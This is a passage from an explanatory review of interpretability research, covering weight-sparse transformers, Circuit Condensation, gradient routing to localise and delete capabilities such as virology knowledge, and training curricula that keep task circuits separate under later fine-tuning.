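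*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* does this by limiting connections. After every training step, the method keeps only the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the others to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. The researchers trained these models on Python code and traced circuits for 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. The circuit that selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

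With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights is both better at predicting text and easier to interpret, but the researchers call such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The main results describe circuits in models at the end of sparse training, not after further fine-tuning. The zeros last only while training keeps enforcing them, so ordinary fine-tuning could create new connections by making those weights non-zero.

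Circuit Condensation starts from a finished model and compacts one behaviour at a time. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring 30%.
3. Train a LoRA correction so that what remains matches the original model's output probabilities.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the behaviour has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity, a measure of error in predicting other text, has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller cut.

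Over four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits were smaller than those from EAP-IG in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without any training gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so the reduction came mostly from changing the model. Circuits shrank about 18-fold for indirect object sentences and repeated sequences, but only 2.7-fold for Python documentation. Some became small enough for a researcher to test every subset of their edges, of which a 13-edge circuit has 8,192. Of the 19 circuits tested this way, 11 contained nothing that could be removed.

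The limits in step 4 cap the measured damage to the model, but a condensed circuit can leave out parts of the original mechanism. For indirect object sentences, the condensed circuit kept 24 heads, 17 of which had roles in the published circuit. Senthil Kumar describes it as a sufficient part of that mechanism, not a reconstruction. The main experiments test the condensed model but do not follow it through later training. Since a LoRA correction is enough to concentrate a behaviour, another could plausibly spread it out again. Zhang and colleagues found that attribution scores became less concentrated after reinforcement learning, although they measured whole models, not condensed circuits.

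### Choosing the location in advance

Gradient routing assigns a capability to a chosen region from the start. Normally every training example can adjust every weight, but in *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block part of the gradient so that examples on a chosen topic adjust mainly one region. The model still uses all its parts to make predictions. LACUNA uses the same idea to place its personal details.

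Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. They directed learning from the forest stories into extra neurons, then deleted those neurons after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. The researchers call this effect absorption. Once the added neurons contain useful features, the model also uses them for unlabelled stories, so it is less likely to learn the same features elsewhere. The method also made the model worse at predicting other stories, especially when more of the training data was directed into the added neurons.

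They also tried the method on a model with 700 million parameters, routing 20 words related to virology into 80 neurons in each of eight layers.

| Stage | Loss on virology text | Loss on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 2.596 | 2.925 |
| After deleting the region | 4.283 | 4.864 |
| After brief recovery training and retraining on two virology texts | 2.778 | 2.957 |

Deleting the region at first damaged general text more than virology, so the region held much besides its intended topic. Recovery training on general text repaired most of that damage, while virology stayed 0.182 worse than before. These figures don't include any loss from using routing itself. Measuring that would require a comparison with an ordinary model.

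Cloud and colleagues' retraining experiments test whether a deleted ability comes back. A developer who keeps the region, perhaps to monitor when the model uses it, needs to know whether the ability stays there as training continues without the masks. The experiments do not address this, and LACUNA does not settle it. When Boglioni and colleagues trained their models further to answer questions, they changed only the last two layers, which they had kept free of the personal details.

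The order of the training data can also separate capabilities, and some evidence for this comes from later training. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, taught two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last item of a short string, depending on examples in the prompt. One group saw the two tasks equally often throughout, while the other began with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an even mix.

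All 100 models with the uneven start learned both tasks, compared with 22 of the 100 trained on an even mix. Separation therefore did not reduce accuracy here, though the researchers note that ordering the data to improve deep learning has had mixed results. In the evenly trained models that learned both tasks, disabling attention in the second layer reduced accuracy on each task to about 50% or less. In the models with the uneven start, it reduced accuracy to 2% on copying the first item but left it at 99% on copying the last item.

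Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to refuse one of the tasks. Models with separate circuits mostly kept doing the other task, while the evenly trained models often refused both tasks early in fine-tuning. Activation patching after fine-tuning showed that refusal depended on the components that had mattered most for copying. Refusal still depended on second-layer attention alone in the evenly trained models, and on both attention and the MLP in the models with separate circuits.

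This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether an arrangement survives further training. It covers one round of fine-tuning in very small models, and the patching located the new refusal behaviour. Repeating the original experiment on the task the models kept would show whether copying still depended on the same parts.
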